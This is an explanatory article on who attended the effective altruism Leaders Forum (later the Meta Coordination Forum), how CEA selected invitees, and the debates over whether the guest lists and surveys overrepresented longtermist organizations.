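# Who attended the EA Leaders Forum and how invitees were selected

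## What the forum is, what it has been called and how large it has been

The EA Leaders Forum is an annual, invitation-only meeting of people who lead, staff, fund or advise organizations in the effective altruism movement. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has run it since 2016. CEA dropped the name "Leaders Forum" in 2020 and now calls the event the Meta Coordination Forum. A few dozen people usually come. CEA decides whom to invite. It has published only partial lists of names, all for 2023 or later.

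Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to do good, and to act on them. Its adherents fund and work on several cause areas, which are broad problems such as global health, animal welfare and the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Longtermists among them prioritize effects on the long-run future, which in practice mostly means reducing existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or some other permanent catastrophe. People in the movement also distinguish direct work on one problem, such as distributing malaria nets, from "meta" work, which builds or steers the movement or compares causes. Examples of meta work include training the organizers of student groups and researching how much money animal welfare should get relative to AI safety.

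The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) does meta work for the movement as a whole. *2022 was a year of continued growth for CEA and our programs* (2022), by its executive office, says CEA runs conferences, supports local and university groups and operates the EA Forum, a discussion website. CEA also runs the Leaders Forum, which is a meeting and is separate from the website. In early 2019 CEA had 20 staff and ten projects that took up much of their time, including the Leaders Forum, according to *Mistakes we've made*, CEA's public list of its own errors.

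A few other organizations recur in the forum's history. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a large funder of EA projects, including longtermist ones and work on global health and farm animals. 80,000 Hours advises people on careers that do good, and ran the forum's surveys in 2017 and 2018. GiveWell evaluates charities, mostly in global health, and recommends where to donate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, works on the dangers of AI more capable than humans. The Future of Humanity Institute, at Oxford University, studied existential risks and the long-run future until it closed on 16 April 2024. The Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, was set up for philosophers and economists to study how to choose among ways of doing good.

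### Purpose

CEA first intended the event as a space for core members of the community to coordinate and discuss strategy. By 2019 its staff said they mainly invited people who help to shape the movement's overall direction, whatever their cause, rather than people who mostly do research within one cause. They added a clarification from the organizer, Amy Labenz, that the forum was meant less for discussing recruitment than for discussing the movement's goals, health and trajectory. A typical question was how much priority growth should get, rather than how to introduce newcomers to EA.

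Later editions had narrower agendas. The 2020 meeting was about EA's target audience and its relationship to longtermism. The 2023 meeting followed the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major EA donor, and a surge of public interest in AI. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) announced that it wanted the meeting to help key people in meta work make better plans for the next two years. It planned briefings from experts in the main cause areas, discussions of disputed strategic questions, and a session near the end in which attendees would rank project proposals and agree on who would lead them. The themes in 2024 were EA's public image and funding.

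CEA has said repeatedly that the forum is not a decision-making body and that attendees remain free to act as they like. But in the 2023 announcement, the organizers acknowledged that playing down the event might suit them, since it would invite less scrutiny. They expected many important decision-makers to attend, thought the discussions might influence what those people did, and saw a risk that the forum would further entrench their roles. This influence is modest, but it is enough to give people who weren't invited a reason to care about the guest list.

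EA Global, CEA's series of large conferences, has a different purpose from the forum. CEA intends it to cover a broad range of topics that interest the community, and people apply to attend. *A reflection on EA Global London 2025* (2025), by one of that conference's organizers, describes dozens of talks, workshops and office hours. *CEA's 2020 Annual Review* (2020) reports that CEA hosted 4,252 attendees at six virtual events and 30 at the forum in 2020, when the pandemic had moved everything online.

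CEA also measures the forum differently from its conferences. Its main metric for conferences is the number of new connections, where a connection is someone whom an attendee would now feel comfortable asking for a favour. *CEA's events team* (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2021) projects about 11,285 connections from that autumn's EA Global in London, including its online part, and around 200 from the forum. For the forum, it gives more space to how attendees compared their time there with what they would otherwise have done. Of the 40 attendees, 22 had replied by then. By their own judgment, 19 of them found the forum a better use of their time, and nine rated it three to ten times as valuable.

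### Names

The meetings of 2016 to 2019 were called the "EA Leaders Forum", and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) later listed its use of that name among its mistakes. CEA wrote that over time it had invited people disproportionately from organizations with a longtermist worldview or a focus on global catastrophic risks. It said it should have stopped using the name once the event "no longer involved a representative group of EA community leaders." Max Dalton, CEA's executive director, had already said in 2019 that he thought the name was probably a mistake. He preferred to describe the attendees as some people whom CEA staff found it useful to bring together for a few days. Some of his colleagues worried that a new name would cause confusion and take effort to introduce.

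CEA renamed the event "Coordination Forum" in 2020. In its list of mistakes, CEA explains the new name by saying that the event is for building relationships and stimulating discussion, "rather than making decisions for the community." The EA Forum's topic page on the event, *Meta Coordination Forum*, cites that list but gives nearly the opposite explanation, that the name emphasized coordination and decision-making in place of community leadership. The discrepancy may have arisen in editing, since the page's edit history shows that an earlier version gave no reason for the name, an editor then supplied one, and the citation came in a later edit. CEA's explanation deserves more weight because CEA chose the name.

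The date of the third name is also a little uncertain. The topic page lists "Meta Coordination Forum" from 2022 onwards, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) uses "Coordination Forum" for 2020 and 2021 in its list of mistakes. But in a November 2021 post, CEA called that September's meeting the "EA Meta Coordination Forum", though a footnote in the same post used "Coordination Forum". Both names were evidently in use in 2021.

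The "Meta" in "Meta Coordination Forum" describes both the guest list and the agenda. *Meta Coordination Forum 2023* (2023), by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), says the word refers to community building, "upstream of 'direct' work". In *michel's Quick takes*, michel (2023), one of the 2023 organizers, described an event for senior people at organizations and programs that build the community or particular fields, such as CEA, 80,000 Hours and one Open Philanthropy team, which works to expand the capacity for dealing with global catastrophic risks. CEA presents the Meta Coordination Forum as the successor to the earlier forums, though it said in 2023 that the new event differed in some important ways.

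### Size

Published figures for the forum's size variously count the people CEA invited (invitees), those who came (attendees) and those who answered the survey that went with the event (respondents). A dash in the table means that no figure is known for that year.

| Year | Invitees | Attendees | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 100 | 62 | – |
| 2017 | – | – | – |
| 2018 | – | – | – |
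| 2019 | 58 on the initial list | – | 56 people received the survey, 33 answered |
| 2020 | – | 30, online | – |
| 2021 | – | 40 | – |
| 2022 | – | – | – |
| 2023 | – | about 40 | 43 planned to attend; 45 received the survey, 41 answered |
| 2024 | – | 39 | about 40 expected |
| 2025 | – | – | – |
| 2026 | – | – | – |

CEA staff gave the 2016 figures and the 2019 figure of 58 in reply to readers of the 2019 survey who asked how CEA had chosen the invitees. The 2023 count of 43 dates from about two weeks before the meeting, and CEA afterwards wrote only of "about 40 people". The 2024 meeting, near Santa Cruz, California, had 39 attendees, according to David Solar's post-event summary, *Meta Coordination Forum 2024* (2024).

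Most of the gaps are years when CEA held the event but published little about it. The EA Forum topic page describes the event as annual since 2016. CEA's review of 2022 mentions "a coordination forum for EA leaders" among that year's smaller gatherings, without a headcount. The evidence for 2025 is indirect. That September, two people posted four papers between them on the EA Forum labelled "MCF 2025 memo", on subjects such as fundraising for effective charities and programs for busy professionals. Attendees had also shared memos of this kind in 2023 and 2024.

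The forum shrank after 2016. CEA staff said in 2019 that the first meeting was not as focused on any particular topic. The next year CEA concentrated on the movement itself, including the health of the community, its strategy and the risks to it, and this "naturally led to a smaller, more focused invite list." Staff described the event as having become "a bit smaller over time", but this understates the change, as invitations fell by roughly two fifths between 2016 and 2019. If invitees had accepted at the 2016 rate, about 36 people would have come in 2019, though CEA published no attendance figure for that year.

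Since then the size has changed little. About 40 people attended each in-person meeting for which attendance is known, and 30 attended the online meeting in 2020. The 2021 meeting might have been somewhat larger if American entry restrictions during the pandemic had not kept some key people away. CEA said it should have planned more for that possibility and asked people earlier about dates and places. Any change in the mix of organizations after 2019 therefore happened within a group of fairly constant size.

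### What the records cover

The record for 2017 to 2019 consists of surveys. 80,000 Hours published the results for 2017 and 2018, and CEA published those for 2019, with lists of the organizations where respondents worked. For both 2023 and 2024, CEA published the names of 31 people who had agreed to be listed, about three quarters of those it expected to attend. These lists do not give employers. CEA also published a list of 31 people it had invited to take the 2023 survey, 30 of whom are also on that year's list of people planning to attend. For the other years, there is at most a headcount.

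The list of survey respondents is an imperfect guide to who was invited, and even less reliable as a guide to who attended. In 2019 CEA emailed its survey to 56 people, and 33 replied. CEA staff said that quite a few organizations had invitees who didn't fill in the survey. Some people who did fill it in didn't attend the meeting. Of the respondents, 27 worked at the 13 organizations named in the published list. Three more worked at organizations so small that naming them would have identified the person, and the other three were large donors or advisers who did not work at an EA organization.

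CEA also assigned each respondent to only one organization, although some invitees advised a second or sat on its board. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, is not on the 2019 list. It was then a CEA project, and CEA staff represented it at the meeting. After a reader named seven organizations that seemed to be missing, CEA checked its invitation emails and found that it had invited people from three of them. An organization's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that CEA did not invite anyone from it. Being listed is stronger evidence of an invitation, since the survey went only to invitees, but the person invited may not have been the organization's leader, because respondents included other staff.

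Some of the information is missing for privacy reasons. In 2019, CEA planned to answer yes or no for each organization on a reader's list. It dropped the plan after one organization asked it not to answer, because answering for all the others would have shown which one had objected. In 2023 and 2024, individual attendees could choose whether to appear on the public list, and some preferred not to. CEA had also promised to publish a list of projects from the 2023 meeting that still needed someone to run them. It dropped this plan in December 2023, saying that its earlier posts about the forum had drawn little attention and that the organizers would have had to check with each project's owner what they could share.

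## Which organizations were represented from 2017 to 2019

The three published lists of survey respondents name 24 organizations, ten of which appear every year. The 2017 and 2018 lists mix forum attendees with people who weren't there, and 80,000 Hours did not mark which were which. The 2019 list covers only invitees. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports a survey that most respondents answered at the forum in Oakland, California, in August 2017. 80,000 Hours then emailed the survey to organizations that had not attended. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reports a second survey, which most respondents answered around the time of the Oakland forum in June 2018. The surveyors also emailed the previous year's participants to fill some gaps.

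The response rate fell each year, from 86% to about two thirds and then to 59%. In the table, a dash means the organization is not on that year's list.

| Organization | Main work | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | career advice | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| AI Impacts | research on the future of AI | 1 | 1 | – |
| Animal Charity Evaluators | evaluating animal charities | 1 | 2 | 1 |
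| Center for Applied Rationality | workshops on reasoning | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | AI safety research at Berkeley | – | 1 | – |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | building the EA movement | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | existential risk research at Cambridge | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Charity Science: Health | vaccination reminders in India | 1 | 1 | – |
| DeepMind | AI company | 1 | 1 | 1 |
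| Effective Altruism Foundation | movement building, and research on reducing suffering | – | – | 2 |
| Effective Giving | advice to large donors | – | – | 1 |
| Foundational Research Institute | research on preventing future suffering | 2 | 2 | – |
| Future of Humanity Institute | existential risk research | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| GiveWell | evaluating charities | 2 | 1 | – |
| Global Priorities Institute | research on comparing causes | 1 | 2 | 2 |
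| Good Food Institute | alternatives to animal products | – | – | 1 |
| Leverage Research | research on psychology and society | 1 | – | – |
| LessWrong | discussion website about rationality | – | 1 | – |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | AI safety research | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Open Philanthropy | grantmaking | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| OpenAI | AI company | – | 1 | – |
| Rethink Charity | support for EA groups and projects | 1 | 2 | – |
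| Sentience Institute | research on widening moral concern | 1 | 1 | – |
| SparkWave | software start-ups | – | 1 | – |
| Small organizations that CEA did not name | | – | – | 3 |
| Unaffiliated or other | | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| **Sum of the entries** | | **36** | **37** | **33** |

80,000 Hours gave its 2017 total as 38, but its entries add up to 36. It published two versions of the list. The main text omits DeepMind and puts six people under "Other", while the appendix lists one person at DeepMind and five unaffiliated. The appendix is probably the fuller version, since 80,000 Hours said the survey covered 17 organizations, and the count reaches 17 only with DeepMind. A reader's tally from the time also has one respondent there. 80,000 Hours called DeepMind "a slightly odd inclusion" and explained that the person had recently left a job at another organization on the list.

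The 2017 forum has no published headcount, but the same report includes figures that imply roughly 37 people came. 80,000 Hours ran a second, shorter survey of people at the forum and estimated that the 22 who answered were about 60% of attendees.

### Roles

None of the lists gives job titles, but the surveyors described the respondents in general terms. In 2017 they were usually senior staff. When someone did not answer, 80,000 Hours asked the next most senior person at the organization if necessary. Nine of that year's respondents were dedicated global priorities researchers, whose main work is comparing causes. Of the five respondents without an affiliation, three were researchers not then working at an EA organization and two were major donors. In 2018 the surveyors added some community leaders who worked outside EA organizations.

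The 2019 respondents were a broader group than before, but they came from fewer organizations. Gertler (2019) writes in *EA Leaders Forum*, the write-up of that year's survey, that the forum brings together "executives, researchers, and other experienced staffers". Three of the respondents were large donors or advisers. Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute, 80,000 Hours, CEA and the Global Priorities Institute accounted for 15 of the 31 people at named organizations in 2017, 13 of 32 in 2018 and 18 of 27 in 2019.

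### The dispute over the 2017 sample

Jacy Reese of the Sentience Institute, who had taken the 2017 survey, objected to it in a comment on 80,000 Hours' EA Forum post announcing the results. 80,000 Hours had presented the answers as the views of EA leaders. Respondents strongly favored donations to movement building and the long-term future, which Reese thought was unsurprising given the sample. He assigned each organization to a cause and counted 14 respondents in meta work, 12.5 in far-future work (his term for longtermist work), 3 in poverty and 1.5 in animal welfare. The halves appear because he split his own employer between animal welfare and the far future. He left out the five unaffiliated respondents but guessed that their distribution was similar.

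The disagreement was about which organizations belong to the movement. 80,000 Hours had tried to include at least one person from every organization with full-time staff and founders who strongly identified with effective altruism. Rob Wiblin, its director of research, gave slightly wider criteria in his reply to Reese. An organization qualified if it was a founding part of the movement, if its founders identified strongly with the movement, or if most of its current leaders identified with effective altruism more than with any other community. Wiblin thought this was "a natural grouping" and invited corrections if he had missed an organization whose leaders he did not know.

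By this rule, 80,000 Hours left out the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, and Mercy for Animals, although many people in the movement donated to them. In 2018 it acknowledged that its criteria excluded every charity that GiveWell or Animal Charity Evaluators recommended. Reese argued that such a rule favors young fields. Global health and animal advocacy had established organizations long before effective altruism existed, so people in the movement could fund or join those. Few organizations worked on the far future, so people in the movement founded their own. He also doubted that 80,000 Hours had applied the rule evenly, because the list omitted the Good Food Institute, even though its founders had explicitly set it up on EA principles and its staff often said so.

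Reese's point about young fields is persuasive, and the exceptions that 80,000 Hours made strengthen it. DeepMind was on the list in 2017 because of one employee's previous job. 80,000 Hours added people in 2018 at OpenAI and at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Wiblin had said the year before did not meet the definition. All three organizations work on AI, and 80,000 Hours made no comparable exception in its main survey for anyone at a large health or animal charity.

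Wiblin replied that the results were informative about the groups surveyed, which the article listed near the start, even if they didn't represent every organization a reader might want. He conceded that GiveWell was underrepresented, and called this the main problem with the question about causes. Judging from the weights 80,000 Hours used for some averages, GiveWell had about a fifth of the surveyed organizations' combined budget, but it had only two respondents. They gave Wiblin a single vote on the question about causes and no numbers, because they did not have a clear enough view. He added that people who specialized in one cause tended to skip the question. He gave more weight to researchers who compare causes professionally, and their votes were similar to everyone else's.

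### A count by cause over three years

Reese counted only the 2017 list, but his categories can also be applied to the 2018 and 2019 lists. He had already classified 16 of the 20 organizations named in 2018 and 10 of the 13 named in 2019. The other four from 2018 were the Center for Human-Compatible AI, OpenAI, LessWrong and SparkWave. The table below excludes unaffiliated respondents and those at organizations that CEA did not name.

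| Category | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 14 | 13 | 15 |
| Far future | 12.5 | 12.5 | 8 |
| Poverty | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Animal welfare | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Doubtful | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **People at named organizations** | **31** | **32** | **27** |
| Far-future share | 40% | 39–45% | 30–37% |
| AI-specific organizations | 4 | 5 | 2 |

The ranges reflect organizations that are hard to classify. LessWrong resembles the Center for Applied Rationality, which Reese counted as far future because it had recently adopted that mission, but LessWrong also covers many other topics. SparkWave's start-ups fit none of his categories well. Without the one respondent from each, the far-future share in 2018 is 12.5 out of 32 (39%), and with them it is 14.5 (45%). In 2019 the doubtful case is the Effective Altruism Foundation. It was the parent of the Foundational Research Institute, which Reese counted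 as far future, but it also did movement building. The far-future share is 8 out of 27 without its two respondents and 10 out of 27 with them. Effective Giving is listed under meta because it advised donors.

The classification of Open Philanthropy affects the share more than any of these. Reese counted it as meta because it funds many causes, but its staff mostly work on particular ones, and the lists do not show which. If all its respondents worked on the far future, the far-future share would be 56% in 2017, 52–58% in 2018 and 52–59% in 2019, and the apparent fall in 2019 would disappear.

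The AI-specific organizations (AI Impacts, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and OpenAI) had four respondents in 2017, five in 2018 and two in 2019. These figures undercount people who worked on AI, since the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy also employed some, but the figures show no shift toward organizations devoted to AI.

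The fall in the far-future share could be chance, because each respondent is worth three to four percentage points. Three more far-future respondents in 2019 would have brought the share back to its 2017 level, and CEA had 23 invitees who did not answer that year. The disappearance of poverty organizations is more striking but could also be chance. If three poverty respondents were distributed at random among the 58 people at named organizations in 2017 and 2019, all three would be in the 2017 group about one time in seven. The lists are better evidence of a persistent imbalance than of a change, because far-future respondents outnumbered poverty respondents by at least four to one every year.

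The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) later admitted that its invitations had come to favor longtermist organizations. These numbers clearly show that imbalance, but the far-future share did not grow in the lists. CEA could see its full invitation lists, so its account may still be right. The change may also have happened before 2017, by which time the forum had already shrunk from its first meeting.

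### 80,000 Hours' tests for bias in 2018

A year after the exchange with Reese, 80,000 Hours considered whether the forum's organizers had been more likely to invite longtermists, and whether this explained the survey's results. Respondents had rated four EA Funds, each of which pools donations and makes grants in one area. The median respondent in 2018 thought a donation to the Long-Term Future Fund did about 1.7 times as much good as one to the EA Community Fund. They rated the EA Community Fund ten times as high as the Animal Welfare Fund and twenty times as high as the Global Development Fund. By contrast, in a 2017 survey of 1,450 people in the wider community, 41% named poverty reduction as their top priority.

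80,000 Hours sorted the 36 respondents by their own field rather than their employer's. Ten (28%) worked on the long-term future, eight on meta-research, seven on movement building, four on animal welfare, two on poverty and five on something else. The sample did lean toward longtermism, though less than the count by organization suggests. 80,000 Hours pointed out that the imbalance need not come from biased invitations, because leaders who become convinced that a cause matters most will tend to work on it. That is true, but the counts are consistent with either explanation.

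It then gave each organization a single vote, split among its respondents, and found that this did not substantially change any conclusion. This test is weaker than it sounds because it corrects for organizations that sent too many people, but not for a list with too many organizations of one kind. Equal votes give far-future organizations more weight, since there were many of them and most sent only one or two people. By Reese's categories, they made up at least 9.5 of the 20 organizations (48%), compared with 39% of the people.

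For the most informative test, 80,000 Hours sent an extra survey to 20 people at GiveWell, or at charities that GiveWell or Animal Charity Evaluators had at some point recommended, who had primarily identified as effective altruists before taking their jobs. Thirteen replied: three from The Humane League, two each from GiveWell, ProVeg and Compassion in World Farming, and one each from IDinsight, Charity Science: Health, Fortify Health and the Good Food Institute. Two did not feel able to judge the Long-Term Future Fund, which left six people in animal welfare and five in poverty. The table shows how many people thought each fund was the most cost-effective, with ties split.

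| Fund | Main survey, 2017 | Main survey, 2018 | Extra survey, animal welfare staff | Extra survey, poverty staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future | 11.75 | 18 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| EA Community | 6.75 | 7 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Animal Welfare | 1.75 | 2 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Global Development | 2.75 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The 2018 figures for the last two funds are uncertain because an appendix to the same report gives their percentages the other way round.

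The ratings depended on who answered. The median respondent in the extra survey rated the Animal Welfare Fund a third above the Long-Term Future Fund, while the main survey had put it far below. But 47% of the extra survey's respondents still chose the Long-Term Future or EA Community Fund over the funds for their own causes. 80,000 Hours noted that nobody in the main survey who worked on movement building or the long-term future preferred the Animal Welfare or Global Development Fund. When it pooled the two groups, the median rating of the Long-Term Future Fund was still more than four times that of the Animal Welfare Fund and ten times that of the Global Development Fund.

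80,000 Hours took this as some evidence that its finding was robust, but warned that the extra sample was small and its answers varied widely. The pooled result deserves less weight than the separate ones because the 27 people from the main survey outnumbered the 11 newcomers and largely determined the median. The newcomers had also identified with effective altruism before they joined their charities, so the test could not capture the views of other health and animal workers. It also measured opinions of the funds, which are only indirect evidence about whom the organizers invited.

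In *New data suggests the 'leaders'' priorities represent the core of the community*, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours (2020) defended the surveys on different grounds. He accepted that the forum's group was "selected to be more into longtermism than the average", but compared its answers with those of the most engaged people in the EA Survey, which anyone can take. Forum respondents in 2019 wanted on average 54% of the movement's resources to go to longtermist causes. Of the roughly 450 people who rated themselves most engaged in the EA Survey, 48% named a longtermist cause as their top priority, though Todd acknowledged that the two questions were different. A commenter objected that the two groups might agree because people who disagreed with longtermism had drifted away or stopped describing themselves as engaged. Todd granted that this might be a factor, but thought it would mean that the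 movement was losing people over its unusual causes, not that its leaders disagreed with its most engaged members.

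## How CEA chose invitees in 2019 and why the choice was disputed

CEA did not explain how it had chosen the 2019 invitees until readers asked. On 11 November 2019, Gertler, who then worked at CEA, posted the survey results on the EA Forum with a list of the organizations where respondents worked. Commenters asked why some organizations were on the list and others weren't. Gertler answered many of them, and Max Dalton, CEA's interim director at the time of the forum, described the selection procedure.

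### The procedure and the criterion

Amy Labenz, who ran the event, drew up a longlist and asked some outside advisers for suggestions. Labenz, Dalton and their colleague Julia Wise then voted yes, no or maybe on each person, often with comments. Labenz made the final decision based on the votes. Dalton did not name the advisers or mention any target for particular causes or organizations. Gertler, who had no part in the selection, called the process "relatively ad hoc".

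CEA failed to provide strong content on animal advocacy at EA Global in 2015 and 2016, which it blames on organizers who were not active in that field and did not seek adequate advice. Since 2018, a panel of experts from different cause areas has advised CEA on the conferences' content. The forum's outside advisers may have served a similar purpose less formally, but Dalton didn't say which causes they knew about.

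One commenter found it odd that the list included DeepMind and the Good Food Institute but not the Against Malaria Foundation, GiveDirectly (which gives cash to poor households) or The Humane League. Gertler replied that, under CEA's criterion, invitees should help shape the movement's overall direction. He acknowledged that the line between such people and researchers within one cause was fuzzy, and that other factors could count.

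He gave the Against Malaria Foundation as an example of an important charity whose staff did not fit. He knew of nobody there who had both a strong interest in the movement as a whole and relevant experience of building it. He doubted that its chief executive, Rob Mather, or someone from the Gates Foundation would get much out of most of the sessions. The invitees from organizations such as DeepMind and the Good Food Institute often had a background in movement building, and some had worked directly on other causes. One invitee had run at least three major projects in three different areas.

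This explains why an AI company could be on the list when a leading malaria charity was not. But Jacy Reese had objected that the 2017 survey's rule favored young fields, and the same objection could be made to this criterion, because people who joined established health charities had less reason to gain experience in building the movement.

Gertler first described the forum as focused on "movement building and coordination". Another commenter objected that the list didn't look like the organizations most involved in movement building. Gertler replied that Labenz had clarified that the forum was not mainly about recruitment, and that he had slightly misread an internal document of hers. He agreed that some of the organizations the commenter had in mind did more movement building than some that CEA had invited.

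The critic thought the corrected criterion was sensible but more subjective. Anyone can list the movement-building organizations and invite someone from each, but deciding who shapes the movement's direction depends more on whom the organizers know. The correction weakened the original objection but made the selection harder for outsiders to check. Attending the forum may also help a person gain the influence CEA was looking for.

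### The missing organizations

The same critic thought the respondents came mostly from organizations focused on longtermism or existential risk, especially risk from AI. The critic estimated that about half were in London and about 30% in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Bay Area figure is right, since 8 of the 27 respondents at named organizations were from Open Philanthropy, MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality.

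The London figure is too high. The critic probably reached half by counting 80,000 Hours, CEA, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Global Priorities Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which had 14 of the 27 respondents. But seven of those 14 worked at the last three, which are or were university centers in Oxford and Cambridge. The broader point about geography holds if the second hub includes Oxford and Cambridge as well as London, because only five respondents worked at organizations outside the two hubs.

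The critic named seven organizations that seemed to be missing even if the forum was about building the movement:

- GiveWell, specifically its strategy and growth staff
- LEAN, a Rethink Charity project that supported local EA groups
- Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people found new charities
- Vegan Outreach, which promotes plant-based eating
- Rethink Priorities, a research organization that was then associated with Rethink Charity
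- One for the World, which asks people to pledge 1% of their income to effective charities
- Founders Pledge, which asks entrepreneurs to commit part of their proceeds to charity

Gertler at first said only that CEA had invited people from some of them. A commenter named Peter called this "highly misleading", but apologized when Gertler said the number was three.

Rethink Charity commented that CEA had not invited it or its associated projects, including Rethink Priorities and LEAN, in 2019, though it had in previous years. If both accounts are right, the three organizations from which CEA had invited people were among the other five. The list of respondents made the omissions look more extensive than they were, though the critic was right about at least four of the seven organizations. Gertler may also have counted people who only advised an organization or sat on its board.

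LessWrong also had no representative at the 2019 forum, according to a commenter whom CEA had invited the year before. The commenter knew of no reason for this but thought CEA was inviting fewer people and organizations in general. LessWrong and Rethink Charity both had respondents in 2018 and none in 2019, so their absence from the 2019 list reflects a lack of invitations. Because Rethink Charity supported the movement in general and LessWrong was close to the part of it most worried about AI, dropping both looks more like a smaller guest list than a deliberate move toward longtermism.

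The critic was more concerned about how people would read the results. Respondents had wanted about 30% of the movement's resources to go to AI, and this number means much less if people who favored other causes were disproportionately missing. The critic compared this to Reese's objection, in the comments on 80,000 Hours' *Survey of leaders in the EA community*, that most readers will not work out the qualifications for themselves. Gertler had warned readers that the results did not represent the whole movement or even every leader of an EA organization, but he had not explained how CEA chose the people it surveyed. He said CEA would consider explaining this if it published such a survey again.

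### The argument over secrecy

Another commenter asked whether CEA had invited representatives of nine organizations, including GiveWell, LessWrong, Charity Entrepreneurship and the Happier Lives Institute. Gertler would confirm only that CEA had invited people from several of them. He explained that some organizations might not want a public connection with effective altruism, for example because they worked mostly with people outside the movement, where its reputation was mixed.

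The commenter thought this was a poor reason to give up so much transparency. All the organizations on the list worked squarely within the movement except the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group in Washington, and possibly Founders Pledge. Outsiders rarely read the EA Forum, and few would be shocked that an organization had been invited. The commenter wondered whether Gertler had given the real reason, and argued that CEA should either keep such a meeting secret or disclose it fully.

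Gertler insisted that the reason was real, since one of the nine had asked him not to answer. He said CEA also worried that readers would make too much of a list produced by such an informal process. But he accepted that CEA had ended up in "an awkward middle ground". It had usually published little about the forum, and by publishing more that year it had raised questions it would not answer.

An employee of MIRI who had not attended defended partial disclosure, arguing that CEA might stop sharing useful material from its meetings if it had to publish everything or nothing. The employee also didn't find it odd that organizations wanted different degrees of association with effective altruism, because some of the world's most influential positions are in places where the movement is less welcome. MIRI was happy with the label, but the employee thought it would be a large mistake for MIRI to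 refuse to deal with anyone who was not.

This is a good argument for letting some invitees stay anonymous, but CEA could have protected them and still answered the main complaint by publishing the number of invitees who worked on each cause, without naming any organization. A commenter had asked for a similar breakdown of the respondents, but Gertler declined because many of them worked on several causes and any count would be fairly subjective. 80,000 Hours had faced the same difficulty in 2018 and still published a count of respondents by field. Even a rough count of all the 2019 invitees would have shown whether they were a more balanced group than those who responded.

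### Dalton's concessions

Dalton largely agreed with the critics. He thought the list probably had some biases, which came from the organizers' networks and their assumptions about particular people and organizations. He said that CEA had been "somewhat loose" about its criteria and should be clearer in future. He also regretted how CEA had presented the survey. The title suggested that EA leaders had identified the movement's priorities and that readers should probably move toward them. He thought the opinions of the people CEA had brought together deserved less weight than that, and he doubted the event's name for the same reason.

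He went further than the critics, saying that CEA had a history of pushing longtermism in "somewhat underhand ways", which made it reasonable to be suspicious of how it treated different causes. His example was the second edition of the *Effective Altruism Handbook*, which CEA published in 2018. He had not consulted enough researchers who were not longtermists, and the book probably gave too much space to AI safety while appearing to represent the whole movement. Joey Savoie's essay *Problems with EA representativeness and how to solve it* quotes a reader who calculated that AI took up 45.7% of the pages on causes. The reader also noted that more than half of each article on animals and global poverty discussed reasons not to choose that cause.

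The handbook shows that the same organization had recently presented its staff's views as those of the movement. Dalton called this a mistake, which suggests that it was not meant to mislead. The handbook does not show that anyone rigged the guest list, and Dalton did not say that anyone had. The Centre for Effective Altruism lists a third example, the reading list on the movement's main website. From late 2017 until early 2021, the list covered several longtermist causes but not global poverty, then the most popular cause in the EA Survey.

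For the future, Dalton wanted CEA to decide how much attention to give each cause using a method that its staff could not easily skew toward their own preferences. For instance, CEA might pay an independent contractor to find and survey everyone who had spent more than two years working full time on comparing causes. He expected this to be difficult, partly because the contractor would have to look beyond familiar networks. The critic welcomed the idea and suggested that people who had complained about representation could serve as outside advisers on the guest list.

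In a later discussion on the EA Forum, Dalton said he had tried a couple of times to commission such a survey, without success. Linch, a strongly longtermist commenter, objected that people who spend years comparing causes are likely to be those who think the answer is hard to find and unusual. Someone who heard about effective altruism and immediately began donating to fight poverty would rarely be in the sample. Another commenter added that many such experts worked at organizations that would realistically hire only people with a certain worldview, so polling more of them would add little information. CEA would face the same problem as with the forum, since whoever decided who counted as an expert would largely determine the result.

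### Todd's comparison with the EA Survey

In *New data suggests the ‘leaders’’ priorities represent the core of the community*, Benjamin Todd argued that the forum's respondents had much the same priorities as the movement's most engaged half, which he put at 1,000 to 2,000 people. In the 2019 EA Survey, people rated their engagement from 1 to 5, where 5 meant heavy involvement, such as leading a group or working at an EA organization. Todd estimated that only about 40% of engaged people had taken the survey.

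The table gives Todd's figures and those from the 2018 forum survey's question about four funds. In the survey row, the Long-Term Future Fund counts as longtermist, the EA Community Fund as meta, and the Animal Welfare and Global Development Funds as near-term. A dash means Todd gave no figure.

| Group | What people chose | Longtermist | Meta | Near-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum respondents, 2019 | ideal division of resources | 54% | 20% | 24% |
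| EA Survey, engagement of 5 | top cause | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| EA Survey, engagement of 4 or 5 | top cause | 43% | – | 33% |
| Forum respondents, 2018 | most cost-effective fund | 64% | 25% | 11% |

The match is close only for people who chose 5, who were about a fifth of those who answered. When Todd included people who chose 4, making up roughly the top half, the longtermist share was 11 points below the forum's. He called these differences "fairly modest". Among people who chose 3, the most popular causes were global poverty (29.8%) and climate change (19.5%).

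The two surveys also asked different questions. A person can think AI safety is the most important cause and still want a quarter of the money to go to global health, so asking a group for its ideal division of resources could make it look more balanced than asking for its top cause. The 2018 fund question is closer to the one in the EA Survey, and on that question forum respondents were much more longtermist than the engaged group. The comparison is rough because the 2018 question was about funds rather than causes, was asked a year earlier and received 28 votes.

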